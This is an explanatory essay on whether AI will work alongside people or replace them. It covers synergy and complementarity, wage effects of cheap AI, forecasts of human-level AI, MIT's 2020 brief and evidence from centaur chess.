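# Human-AI Teams or Replacement, and How Far Away Human-Level AI Is

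## Complements, substitutes and human-level AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do with their minds, such as reading X-rays, answering customers' questions or writing computer code. An organisation that adopts it can hand a task to the software outright or have a person and the software do it together. Many economists and computer scientists think having them work together gets the most out of both, at least while AI lacks abilities that people have. Judging that view requires clear definitions, because "AI works best with people" and "AI as capable as people" can each mean several things.

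### Three questions about a person and a machine

Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans and gets 70 right, a program gets 85 of the same scans right, and the doctor gets 80 right with the program's advice. The program has helped the doctor, but the pair has done worse than the program alone. The hospital can't work out from these results how many doctors to employ next year or what it will have to pay them.

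*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, gives names to the first two results. Human augmentation means that a person with AI performs better than the person alone. Human-AI synergy means that the two together perform better than either alone. The doctor above has augmentation without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most people have synergy in mind when they talk about the potential of teams, since anyone who could get better results from one member alone would use only that member. Augmentation is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a doctor must sign every report anyway, the hospital wants to know whether AI improves the doctor's performance. On average, the experiments showed augmentation but no synergy, and the same three researchers found that pattern again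 with newer systems in *AutoAnalysis* (2026).

Other researchers call synergy "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write the test as an inequality. If L stands for the average error on a fixed set of cases, the team passes when

L(team) < min{L(person), L(AI)}.

The test is purely relative, as they point out, so an unskilled person and a bad program can pass it by doing less badly together than either does alone. It also ignores the size of the gain and the time the pair spent getting it. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, applies a stricter version case by case. Suppose that at least one of the doctor and the program is right on 95 of the 100 scans. The pair must beat 85 to pass the usual test and 95 to pass the stricter one,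 but no rule for choosing between their two answers can get more than 95 right.

Economists use "complementarity" in a different sense, which is the subject of the third question. In economics, AI complements labour if it raises the value of an hour of human work, and substitutes for labour if it lowers the demand for human work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) treats AI labour and human labour as two such inputs. Below an elasticity of 1, they are complements. Above 1, human wages fall relative to what AI labour earns. At infinity, they are perfect substitutes, and an employer can always swap one for the other at a fixed rate.

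An experiment on a doctor and a program cannot by itself answer this third question, because the answer depends on prices, how much AI there is, and how much more of the product customers want.

### A worked example

Suppose a report needs one draft and one check. A person can write 2 drafts or do 4 checks in an hour, so a report takes her 45 minutes and she finishes 1.33 reports an hour.

In the first case, her AI drafts quickly but cannot check at all. She spends the whole hour checking and finishes 4 reports. The AI has taken over drafting, which used to fill two thirds of her time, and has tripled her hourly output. It is therefore a substitute for her drafting and a complement to her checking. Whether her firm now wants more people or fewer depends on how many reports its customers will buy. If it sells 12 reports a day and can't sell any more, it needs three hours of work instead of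 nine. If cheaper reports more than triple its orders, it needs more hours than before.

Now let the AI check as well. In an hour it makes 20 drafts or 8 checks, which makes it ten times as fast as the person at one task and twice as fast at the other. One might expect her to be useless. Here is the arithmetic for one hour of each:

| Arrangement | Person | AI | Finished reports |
|---|---|---|---|
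| Person alone | 1.33 drafts, 1.33 checks | none | 1.33 |
| AI alone | none | 5.71 drafts, 5.71 checks | 5.71 |
| Both, each making whole reports | 1.33 of each | 5.71 of each | 7.05 |
| Both, with the person only checking | 4 checks | 8.57 drafts, 4.57 checks | 8.57 |

The last arrangement yields about 22% more than the one above it from the same two hours, because the person gives up less drafting for each check. In the time it takes to make one check, the AI could write two and a half drafts, while the person could write only half a draft. Economists say she has a comparative advantage in checking, even though she is slower at it than the AI. David Ricardo used this principle to explain why a country can gain from trade even if its partner makes everything more efficiently.

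The pair also has synergy, since 8.57 is more than 5.71. But the AI could also produce 8.57 reports alone by running for an hour and a half. The person's 4 checks are half of the 8 that the AI makes in an hour, so her hour is worth half an AI hour. If the firm can rent as many AI hours as it likes at $10 each, it will never pay her more than $5 an hour. If the price drops to $1, her ceiling drops to 50 cents. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is something useful for her to do, but not that she can live on the wage.

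The effect on wages depends heavily on AI hours being cheap and unlimited. While AI hours are scarce, they are expensive, so the ceiling they set on wages is high. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages first rise and then fall as automation spreads through the tasks of an economy. Wages stay high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital. Past a threshold, the two become perfect substitutes at the margin and wages drop steeply. The AI that could only draft fits the stage when wages are rising, while the AI that can do everything and be rented without limit fits the stage past the threshold.

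In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) reaches the same ceiling for a whole economy. He supposes that computers can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation keeps growing. Wages then cannot exceed the cost of the computation needed to replicate the worker. Restrepo rejects the natural objection that, by Ricardo's principle, people and machines would specialise and so leave some work to people. He says it misstates Ricardo, whose original two-country example requires only that at least one country specialise. The other, if it is large enough, makes both goods and fixes their relative price. Likewise, the AI in the table both drafts and checks, and its speed at checking sets the value of her checking.

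In Restrepo's model, average wages end up higher than before, but labour's share of total income goes to zero because everything else grows so much faster. The example shows how a capped wage can still buy more. At $10 an AI hour, a report costs $1.75 to make, so the worker's hourly wage of $5 buys 2.86 reports, whereas an hour of her work before AI produced only 1.33. She is richer measured in reports, but may well be poorer measured in rent or anything else that AI has not made cheaper.

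The example also assumes, generously, that splitting the work costs nothing. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) deals with jobs made of consecutive steps, where AI can run through several in a row before a person verifies the result. Giving a person one of the middle steps breaks the run. The paper proves that, for some costs of the neighbouring steps, it is cheapest to give the middle step to AI, however large the person's advantage on it. So comparative advantage on a single step doesn't always decide who does it. People's advantage in checking may not last either. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes people as "verifiers of last resort", whose value comes from the liability that unverified AI output can create, but calls their long-term position precarious because AI gets better at measuring and checking too.

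### What counts as human-level AI

Human-level AI usually means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can do. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the more common name for roughly the same thing. Neither term is precise enough to forecast a date for, so forecasters use their own definitions, and their predicted dates vary with the definition.

The best-known survey definition of human-level AI is high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told AI researchers that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to consider feasibility, not adoption. In the same survey, run in autumn 2023, they also asked about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better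 and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, although the two dates ought to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

Nobody knows why the gap is so wide. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or that they may think about adoption despite the instruction. Respondents also answered questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations, which may have made them more cautious. The gap remained when the research group AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. The two dates were then 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results.

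Including physical work in the definition of human-level AI can push the date back a long way. Moravec's paradox is the observation that seeing, moving and handling things, which people find effortless, often take far more computation than mathematics or logic. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's model of the economy and finds that people can keep essential physical tasks for a very long time, or permanently if computation stays bounded. A definition that includes physical work may still leave out other difficult abilities. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the definition of AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics but not long-horizon agency, the ability to complete a long project. A system could therefore meet that definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

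Two further definitions leave out physical work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, requires high-quality work at a low price. *My AI Opinions*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, requires only that AI be intelligent enough to do most knowledge work.

| Definition | What AI must be able to do | Allowed cost | Even odds by |
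|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, Grace and colleagues | Every task | Below a human worker's | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour, Grace and colleagues | Every occupation | Below a human worker's | 2116 |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | Up to five times a human worker's | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
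| AGI, Astral Codex Ten | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Not stated | 2034 |

Different people made these forecasts at different times, so the definitions don't account for all of the spread. The first two rows are the most comparable because they come from the same survey.

All four dates are about what AI could do. Alexander separately forecasts when it will actually do the work. His "diffusion gap" is the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI actually doing half of them, and he gives a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten years. Adding ten years to his median date of 2034 gives roughly 2044, though medians don't strictly add. The later date matters more for concerns about wages, and the earlier one for concerns about what a laboratory might build.

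### How to read a median timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when human-level AI will exist. Ideally it gives a probability for every year, but people usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the chance has reached 50%. A median of 2047 means the forecaster thinks human-level AI is as likely to arrive by then as to arrive later or never, not that they expect it in or around 2047.

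The spread of a forecast can matter more than its midpoint. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to them, and averaged the curves across respondents. The average curve gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, about four years after the survey, and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone could therefore accurately cite the same forecast as evidence that HLMI was decades away or that it had a one-in-ten chance of arriving within a few years.

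The central estimate is also less certain than a single year suggests, because it depends on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents were given specific years and estimated the probability of HLMI by each one. Their answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years. The other half were given probabilities and estimated the year HLMI would reach each one, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally.

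Averaging can also hide disagreement. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter put it at 30%, so a median between those figures would describe neither group.

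Some median forecasts depend on a condition that people tend to omit when they repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its median of 2050 applies only if that happens, as do its 25% chance by 2039 and 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and puts the year of even odds somewhere in the later 2050s.

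### The argument for teams

Advocates of human-AI teams argue that because human-level AI is far off, the best use of AI until it arrives is to have people and AI work together. Three MIT authors made a similar argument in a 2020 research brief, and by "far off" they meant many decades.

Even if human-level AI is far away, replacement could be better than a human-AI team for some work. A program far below human level in general can still read scans better than the doctor who consults it, and then, on accuracy at least, the hospital does best to let the program read them alone. A team could also still be better in some respects if human-level AI were close or already here. In the report-writing example, the AI is better than the person at every task, yet the two together produce more in an hour than the AI does alone, though the price of AI sets her wage. Even a certain date for human-level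 AI would therefore not settle which arrangement is better for a given kind of work today.

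## The case for teams in MIT's 2020 brief

In 2018 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up a task force on the future of work, which published the research brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* in December 2020. It was written by Thomas Malone, who ran MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, Daniela Rus, who ran its computer science and AI laboratory, and Robert Laubacher, the associate director of Malone's center. Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) wrote that human-level AI was at least many decades away and that, "therefore", the most promising uses of AI in the foreseeable future would have people and computers working together. Their case for teams depends heavily on that forecast. They also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

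### From missing abilities to superminds

The argument starts with AI's limits in 2020. Malone and colleagues judged it nowhere near people in perception, reasoning, communication or creativity, and thought it usually lacked social intelligence too. Many of the faults they list belong to deep learning, a technique that adjusts the connections in a many-layered network until its outputs match a set of examples, often labelled by hand. Deep learning needed huge amounts of data and computing power, and it was hard to find out why a network had given a particular answer. Small changes to the input could also cause mistakes. When researchers slightly altered the pixels in a picture of a dog, the network labelled it an ostrich. Malone and colleagues thought the underlying problem was a lack of understanding, since a program could translate English into French without any idea of what it was translating.

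Several of these gaps have narrowed a great deal since. But even on the evidence of 2020, it was a large step to conclude that AI would lack these abilities for many decades because it lacked them then, and the three authors spend only a paragraph on it. They describe research under way on nearly every fault they list, but don't estimate how long any of it will take. Their only evidence about dates is that for 60 years forecasters had been placing human-level AI about 20 years ahead. That record is a reason to distrust a new forecast of 20 years, but it gives little reason to predict 60 instead.

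The researchers then divided the work between computers and people. They expected computers to take on more tasks in sensing (reading X-rays), deciding (approving credit, where past cases are plentiful) and creating (drafting routine contracts). They expected people to keep their advantage in other tasks. Comforting a cancer patient takes social skills, and fixing the pipes under a kitchen sink takes physical skill in a space that varies from job to job. Knowing that a caller from out of town probably doesn't want a local restaurant table in five minutes takes common sense, and deciding what to do when a forest fire appears across the freeway takes general intelligence. The researchers did not think this list was permanent, and said they knew of no accurate statement of the form "computers will never be able to...".

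If people and computers are each better at some things, the obvious plan is to let each do what it does best. Malone calls the resulting group a "supermind", which he defines as a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent. Malone and colleagues wanted to talk about computers in the group instead of a "human in the loop", which suggests one person watching over one machine. In a group, software might be one person's tool or assistant, but it might also be a peer or a manager, or trade with people in a market. The internet also lets the group be far larger than an office. Their example is a system for detecting and treating depression in Japan, which Malone's center helped a drug company design. It combines AI, social media and human facilitators. They describe the design but give no results for patients.

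Soon afterwards, in MIT News' *3 Questions*, Malone said that such groups can do things better than either people or computers alone. This is a claim of synergy, which experiments can test, and Malone later co-wrote the review of 106 experiments that found no synergy on average. Rus again discussed the limits of deep learning in the MIT News interview, and neither gave a date for human-level AI.

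Malone and colleagues base their forecast about jobs on history. Agriculture employed 90% of Americans in 1800, 40% in 1900 and less than 2% in 2000. Work moved to factories and then to services, because machines made people richer and people kept finding new things to want. Hardly anyone in 1970 could have imagined the job of wind turbine technician. Malone and colleagues expect this pattern to continue "unless there is a sharp break with the past". They also point out that working people's real wages took several generations to grow in Britain's Industrial Revolution, so their forecast could be right and still not reassure someone who loses a job in the next ten years.

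### Licklider's interim

The idea of a partnership was 60 years old by then. In 1957 J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had turned to computers, tried to record how he spent his working hours. He spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He looked things up, converted other people's figures into comparable form, and spent hours plotting graphs whose meaning was obvious once he finished them. He admitted that one man was a poor sample. But if his days were at all typical, a machine could take over the tasks that filled most of a scientist's day without doing anything people would call thinking.

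Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed a partnership between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle events too unlikely for anyone to have programmed for. Computers would search, calculate and plot fast enough for the two to work through a problem together. At the time, a user might wait a week for an answer.

Licklider called symbiosis between people and computers "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines would one day do most thinking better than people. He was interested in the period before that. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that AI would not do much militarily useful thinking by itself until 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

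Licklider's argument is stronger than the one from 2020 because it assumes much less. He only had to believe that the period of human-computer partnership would last long enough to justify building the machines, and fifteen years would be enough. Later readers don't always mention that he expected this period to end. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) trace today's hopes for human-AI synergy to Licklider and describe his vision as one of computers that augment people rather than simply automate tasks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023) does mention the time limit in *Licklider 1960*, where he takes Licklider's point to be that augmentation may be a temporary phase on the way to full automation, though one long enough to be worth thinking about.

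Licklider also described human-machine systems that he did not count as partnerships. In some large computer systems of the 1950s, he said, the operators were there mainly to do what engineers had failed to automate, "more to help than to be helped". This is awkward for anyone who defines the human role by what machines can't yet do, as Malone and colleagues partly do, because that role shrinks as machines improve. It had already shrunk by 2020. In 1960 Licklider gave computers a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, but the brief lists finding patterns as one of the main things that computers do better than people.

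### Tasks, so-so technologies and bank tellers

The brief's economic argument treats a job as a bundle of tasks. A machine usually takes over some of them, and the worker spends the freed time on the rest or on something new. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) separates three effects that determine whether employment rises or falls. The displacement effect is the drop in demand for labour when a machine takes over a task. The productivity effect raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do, because if automation makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. The reinstatement effect is the added demand for labour from new tasks in which people have the advantage. In this framework, automation by itself always lowers labour's share of income, but it lowers total demand for labour only if the productivity effect is smaller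 than the displacement effect.

A mediocre machine can therefore be worse for workers than a brilliant one. Suppose a shop pays its cashiers $100 to serve its customers. A machine that does the same work for $20 costs the cashiers $100 in wages but frees $80 for lower prices or spending elsewhere. A machine that does it for $95 costs them the same $100 but frees only $5. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines of the second kind "so-so technologies". Malone and colleagues give self-service checkouts and automated telephone menus as examples, and add that these often just hand the employee's work to the customer. They use the idea to warn businesses against AI that merely cuts costs.

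The brief leaves out Acemoglu and Restrepo's less encouraging finding that new tasks have not been keeping up with automation. According to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, the two economists put displacement in the United States at 16% between 1987 and 2016 and reinstatement at only 10%. In the four decades before that, displacement and reinstatement had roughly balanced. So the brief's reassuring history describes only one period, and the most recent period looks worse.

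Bank tellers are the usual example of automation turning out well for workers. Malone and colleagues say that banks kept about as many tellers after introducing cash machines (ATMs), and that the tellers became more like salespeople. The economist James Bessen argued in *Toil and Technology* (2015) that new technology was moving workers into new jobs rather than replacing them altogether. *Creative Destruction from ATMs* (econlife, 2015) reports from his data that between 1985 and 2002 the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000 and the number of tellers from 500,000 to 527,000. ATMs had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

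The total number of tellers held steady even though the average branch employed fewer of them. In an essay quoted by the Hacker News commenter paxys, David Oks says that tellers per branch fell by more than a third between 1988 and 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Two thirds as many tellers per branch in 1.4 times as many branches comes to about 93% of the original number, so the displacement and productivity effects nearly cancelled out. Deregulation also made it easier to open branches in those years, so ATMs were not the only reason the number of branches grew.

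The balance didn't last. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 600,000 tellers in 2008 and about 350,000 in 2023, and the decline was well under way when the brief came out. Branches held up longer, and Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* counts slightly more in 2017 than in 2007. Phones are probably a large part of the reason for the decline in tellers. An ATM does one of the teller's tasks, but the customer still comes to the bank. Customers who can pay bills and deposit cheques on their phones have much less reason to come, so making branches cheaper no longer creates work for tellers. The example shows that the productivity effect can protect an occupation for 20 years or more, but it doesn't show that the protection is permanent.

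### Why firms might replace people anyway

Even if teams create more value than machines alone, firms might still choose the machines. In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gives several reasons. Alan Turing's 1950 test for machine intelligence, which a computer passes if people can't tell its answers from a person's, encouraged technologists to treat copying people as the goal. Managers find it simpler to put a machine into an existing process than to invent a new process around people and machines. Tax rules also reward firms for replacing workers with machines. Brynjolfsson compares two companies that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. Both owe tax on the profit, but only the first also generates payroll taxes and income taxes on wages.

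American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages and nothing comparable on software, which can lead a firm to replace a worker it would otherwise keep. Suppose a worker with AI produces work worth $200,000 a year, for $80,000 in wages and $20,000 in software, while AI alone produces work worth $170,000 for $75,000. The pair leaves $100,000 after costs and the AI alone leaves $95,000. But the payroll tax on the worker's wages is $6,120, which brings the pair down to $93,880, so the firm lets her go. The tax changes the decision only when the two options are close, and she would have kept her job if the pair had been ahead by $20,000 before the tax.

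Brynjolfsson is more worried about power than about tax. Workers a firm can't do without can insist on a share of what they help to make. The "trap" in his title is that once machines can replace them, they lose that bargaining power, and political influence with it, so they can't change the arrangement.

He uses a thought experiment to argue that teams create more value. If the ancient Greeks had automated all the work of their day, they would have had as many clay pots and tunics as they liked, but almost nothing that people value now. Most progress comes from making new things, and he thinks AI that extends what people can do is better suited to that. This argument is persuasive if machines can only copy what already exists, but much less so if they can also invent.

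Early case studies gave little sign that AI was replacing workers. Davenport and Miller, in The Gradient's *AI and the Future of Work*, compared the MIT task force's conclusions with 29 workplaces they had studied. Most used AI to assist workers, and none of the organisations said that anyone had lost a job to it. But Davenport and Miller visited after the systems had started to produce benefits, they relied on the organisations' own accounts, and many of the companies were growing and needed all their staff. The systems also predate ChatGPT. The cases are reasonable evidence that firms could get value from teams, but weak evidence about what firms would do with better AI or in a bad year.

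Malone and colleagues write that the most promising uses of AI "will not involve computers replacing people", which could be read as advice or as a forecast. The advice could be right even if most firms ignore it, but the forecast depends on firms' incentives favoring those uses, and Brynjolfsson thinks they don't. Malone and colleagues seem to have had some doubt about the forecast themselves, since they also recommend that businesses use AI to work with people rather than replace them, which would have little point if businesses were going to do so anyway.

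### From timelines to teams

The brief's own history of farming is the best counterexample to its argument that people and AI will work in teams because human-level AI is far off. The mechanical reaper had no intelligence, and human-level AI was more than a century away, yet machines like it replaced most farm workers. To replace people at a task, a machine only has to do that task well enough and cheaply enough. It doesn't also have to be able to comfort a cancer patient. Malone and colleagues also note that by 2020 the insurer Lemonade was processing routine claims with no person involved, and machines were making many credit decisions.

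One reply is that machines replace people at tasks and hardly ever at whole jobs. Brynjolfsson reports an analysis of 950 occupations that found none that machine learning could take over completely. But people can still lose their jobs when software takes over only part of the work. Malone and colleagues describe call centres where software answers the standard requests and passes the harder ones to people. Suppose one gets 1,000 equally long calls a day and the software settles 700. The call centre is now a human-computer group, and by Malone's definition a supermind, but it also needs 70% fewer staff unless cheaper service brings in a lot more calls. The firm as a whole is a team, even though software has replaced the agents who used to take those 700 calls. Workers can therefore learn very little from a forecast of "teams" that doesn't say how many people will be in them.

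Even if human-level AI arrives next year, machines won't necessarily end up doing all of people's work. People may still have a comparative advantage in part of it, as in the report-writing example. The law may require a person to sign, judge or prescribe, and customers may want a person. In the case of the cancer patient, the brief treats emotional support as a social skill, as though the problem were that computers do it badly. Better computers would fix that problem, but if the patient wants another human being to care, no progress in AI can provide it, and that work will stay with people.

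These protections vary a lot in strength. Legislatures can change the law, and a required human sign-off can become a formality. Preferences for human service vary among customers and probably weaken as the price gap grows. Comparative advantage does little to support people's pay once AI is cheap and plentiful. Still, any one of these protections is reason enough not to conclude that teams are finished because human-level AI is near.

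The claim about teams holds for a given kind of work only if the person adds more to the result than it costs to pay her and to pass the work back and forth, and the firm can't get the same result for less by using more AI. For the claim to reassure workers as well, demand must grow enough, or enough new tasks must appear, to make up for the tasks that machines take over. Neither condition refers to when human-level AI will arrive. A long timeline makes the first condition more likely to hold for some kind of work, since AI will still be bad at something, but a hospital or a bank can't tell from the timeline whether that includes its own work.

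The date matters much more for the forecast about jobs. The farm labourers' descendants found work in factories and offices because no machine could yet do that work. New tasks help workers only if people are better or cheaper at them than machines are, and human-level AI could do most new tasks as soon as they appeared. That would be the "sharp break with the past" that Malone and colleagues set aside. If human-level AI came sooner than the "many decades" they predicted, the claim that AI will create more jobs than it destroys would lose its main support, though the claim about teams could still hold in many occupations.

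## Chess players paired with engines

A chess engine is a program that analyses positions and chooses moves. Engines do nothing else, so they are far from human-level AI, but they overtook the best human players in the late 1990s. For at least ten years after that, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine playing alone. Writers on the future of work have probably cited those years more often than any other example as evidence for human-machine teams.

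### Advanced Chess and freestyle chess

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov to try out a format called Advanced Chess, in which each player consults an engine during the game. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov says he wanted to create the highest level of chess ever played by combining "the best of man and machine". He and Topalov drew 3–3. Both sides had a person and an engine, so the match couldn't show whether the pair was stronger than the engine alone.

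Freestyle chess made that comparison possible, because people, engines and teams of any size could enter the same tournament. The largest series had eight online events between 2005 and 2008. Players call a human-engine team a "centaur".

About 50 teams entered the qualifier for the first event. When the titled players and the strongest machines joined, the favourites included two versions of Hydra, a program that ran on special hardware, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. Both went out before the quarter-finals. Six of the eight remaining teams were titled players with computers, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005). The only engine still playing without a person then lost badly to a grandmaster with a weaker machine. The eighth team, ZackS, had scored 6 out of 7 in the qualifier and 6.5 out of 8 in the main event, and there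 was a rumour that Kasparov was behind it.

ZackS was a team of two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with American ratings of 1685 and just under 1400. (A master is usually rated at least 2200, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%.) ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they used three computers and won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who played with a strong colleague and his own computers.

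### How the amateurs played

Cramton and Stephen explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually began with three or fewer candidate moves, from their own experience or from the engines. Each of them explored different lines, and then they compared how two engines, Shredder and Fritz, evaluated the promising ones. They had studied how each engine evaluated different kinds of position. They also thought they could overcome the "horizon effect", in which an engine misses a consequence just beyond its search depth. A person can do this by playing the line forward a few moves and having the engine search again from there.

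The third game of the final shows that much of their work had little to do with finding the best move. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of online engine games. The two chose a common seventh move over a rarer one because the rarer one might have made Dobrov stop and think. Their preparation lasted until move 17 and gained them two minutes on the clock, and they later used their time advantage to probe the position. At move 23 almost all the engines favoured a pawn move, but the two players chose a queen move that would force Dobrov to put his own queen on a worse square. They won the game. They were less successful in very complicated positions, which they could not work out in an hour, and they nearly lost a quarter-final game that way.

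### From chess to the labour market

Kasparov's essay concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a strong player with a machine and a worse process. ZackS's results were too consistent to attribute to luck. But nobody tested whether process was the explanation by changing it while keeping the same people and computers. Cramton and Stephen also credited their opening preparation, and said they could sometimes play surprisingly good chess without a computer.

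The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess in *Average Is Over* (2013) as a model for the labour market, where he expected people who work well with intelligent machines to prosper. Business writers also applied freestyle chess to work. The blog post *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) told managers that their next competitor would be "a human who works better with a machine than you do".

Even if the model was right, it was bad news for many skilled workers. Two club players could now use software to make up for lacking the skill that grandmasters had spent years acquiring. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players' results in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that the ability to compete with engines was unrelated, or even negatively related, to ability at ordinary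 chess. Skill at selecting, configuring and tuning the engines mattered more. So the engines complemented that skill but substituted for skill at ordinary chess, which was the one most of the experts had.

### Measuring the human contribution

One team's victory is weak evidence of how much people add on average. The best measurement comes from Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle events with 849 by engines playing alone, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Freestyle teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice, compared with about 50 if the two groups had been even. But the teams' errors were slightly larger on average than the engines'.

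The two results are hard to reconcile, partly because the conditions differed. Half of the engine performances came from matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The engines made their smallest errors in those slower games. The matching result also has a weakness, since agreeing with Stockfish isn't quite the same as playing well. On balance the data favour the teams, though less clearly than the tournament results do.

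The people in freestyle teams were certainly doing more than passing on an engine's moves. Regan, Biswas and Zhou found in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* that human players steer games towards positions with fewer reasonable options and earlier resolutions, even in freestyle teams. This is evidence that people influenced the teams' play, but it doesn't show whether they improved it.

In *Playing Chess With the Devil*, Lipton and Regan (2015) give a simple case in which a weak player improves an engine. Suppose the engine plays perfectly except in one position, and Alice, the weak player, wants to catch the mistake. For each move she could make, she has the engine play both sides from there to the end of the game. If the engine's recommended move leads to a loss and another move leads to a win, she plays the other one. Alice and the engine together play perfectly, though neither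 does alone.

Alice needs patience for this but no understanding of chess, and a short program could do her part. One of the blog's readers raised a similar problem with freestyle results. Combining several independent answers tends to beat relying on one, so a person choosing among engines should be compared with a program choosing among the same engines. ZackS had several engines, so we can't tell from its victory how much of the advantage came from having two people and how much from having more than one engine.

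### As the engines improved

By 2007 an engine playing alone could compete with most teams. A 32-processor machine with no human partner came first among 112 participants in the opening stage of the sixth freestyle event (ChessBase, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, 2007) and sixth in the final (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). Vasik Rajlich, who developed the engine Rybka, won the event with his wife Iweta, an international master. Teams consistently took first place in the series, so they kept their lead until at least 2008, 11 years after Deep Blue's victory.

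The end of that lead is much less well documented. Lipton and Regan wrote in 2015 that people with computers had been better than computers alone "at least until recently". In a comment that avturchin reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (2018), the essayist Gwern said the centaur era had lasted "barely a decade" and the person had become a liability. He gave no data, but there are good reasons to think he was right.

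In *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, Jacobs puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human ever. Taken literally, that gap means Carlsen would score about 1% against Stockfish. The comparison is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) point out in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* that someone advising a much stronger partner has fewer and fewer chances to improve its decisions but still has plenty of chances to make them worse.

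A simulation in *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) supports this. It paired Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the "manager", chose between them. When the partners were nearly equal in strength, Maia alone scored 40% against Stockfish and Leela alone 35%, but the pair scored 54% with a manager trained on the results of past games. When Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with stronger versions and strengthened the opponent to match, the gain shrank, and it disappeared in the two most unequal teams.

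Even then, Maia, the weaker partner, sometimes had the better move. An "oracle" manager, which could simulate the opponent's replies in advance, still made large gains with the unequal teams, but no manager usable in a real game could reliably identify when Maia's move was better.

The simulation also shows that synergy can be the wrong goal. One of the managers for the evenly matched pair was a strong version of Stockfish. It never got the team above about 50%, but it would have scored 94% by playing its own moves.

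Correspondence chess players have days for each move, so a remaining human contribution might be easiest to find there. The international federation doesn't forbid engines, though Regan says even finalists see grey areas in using them. Most games at the top now end in draws, which is what one would expect if people added nothing, but also if people and engines together played almost perfectly on both sides.

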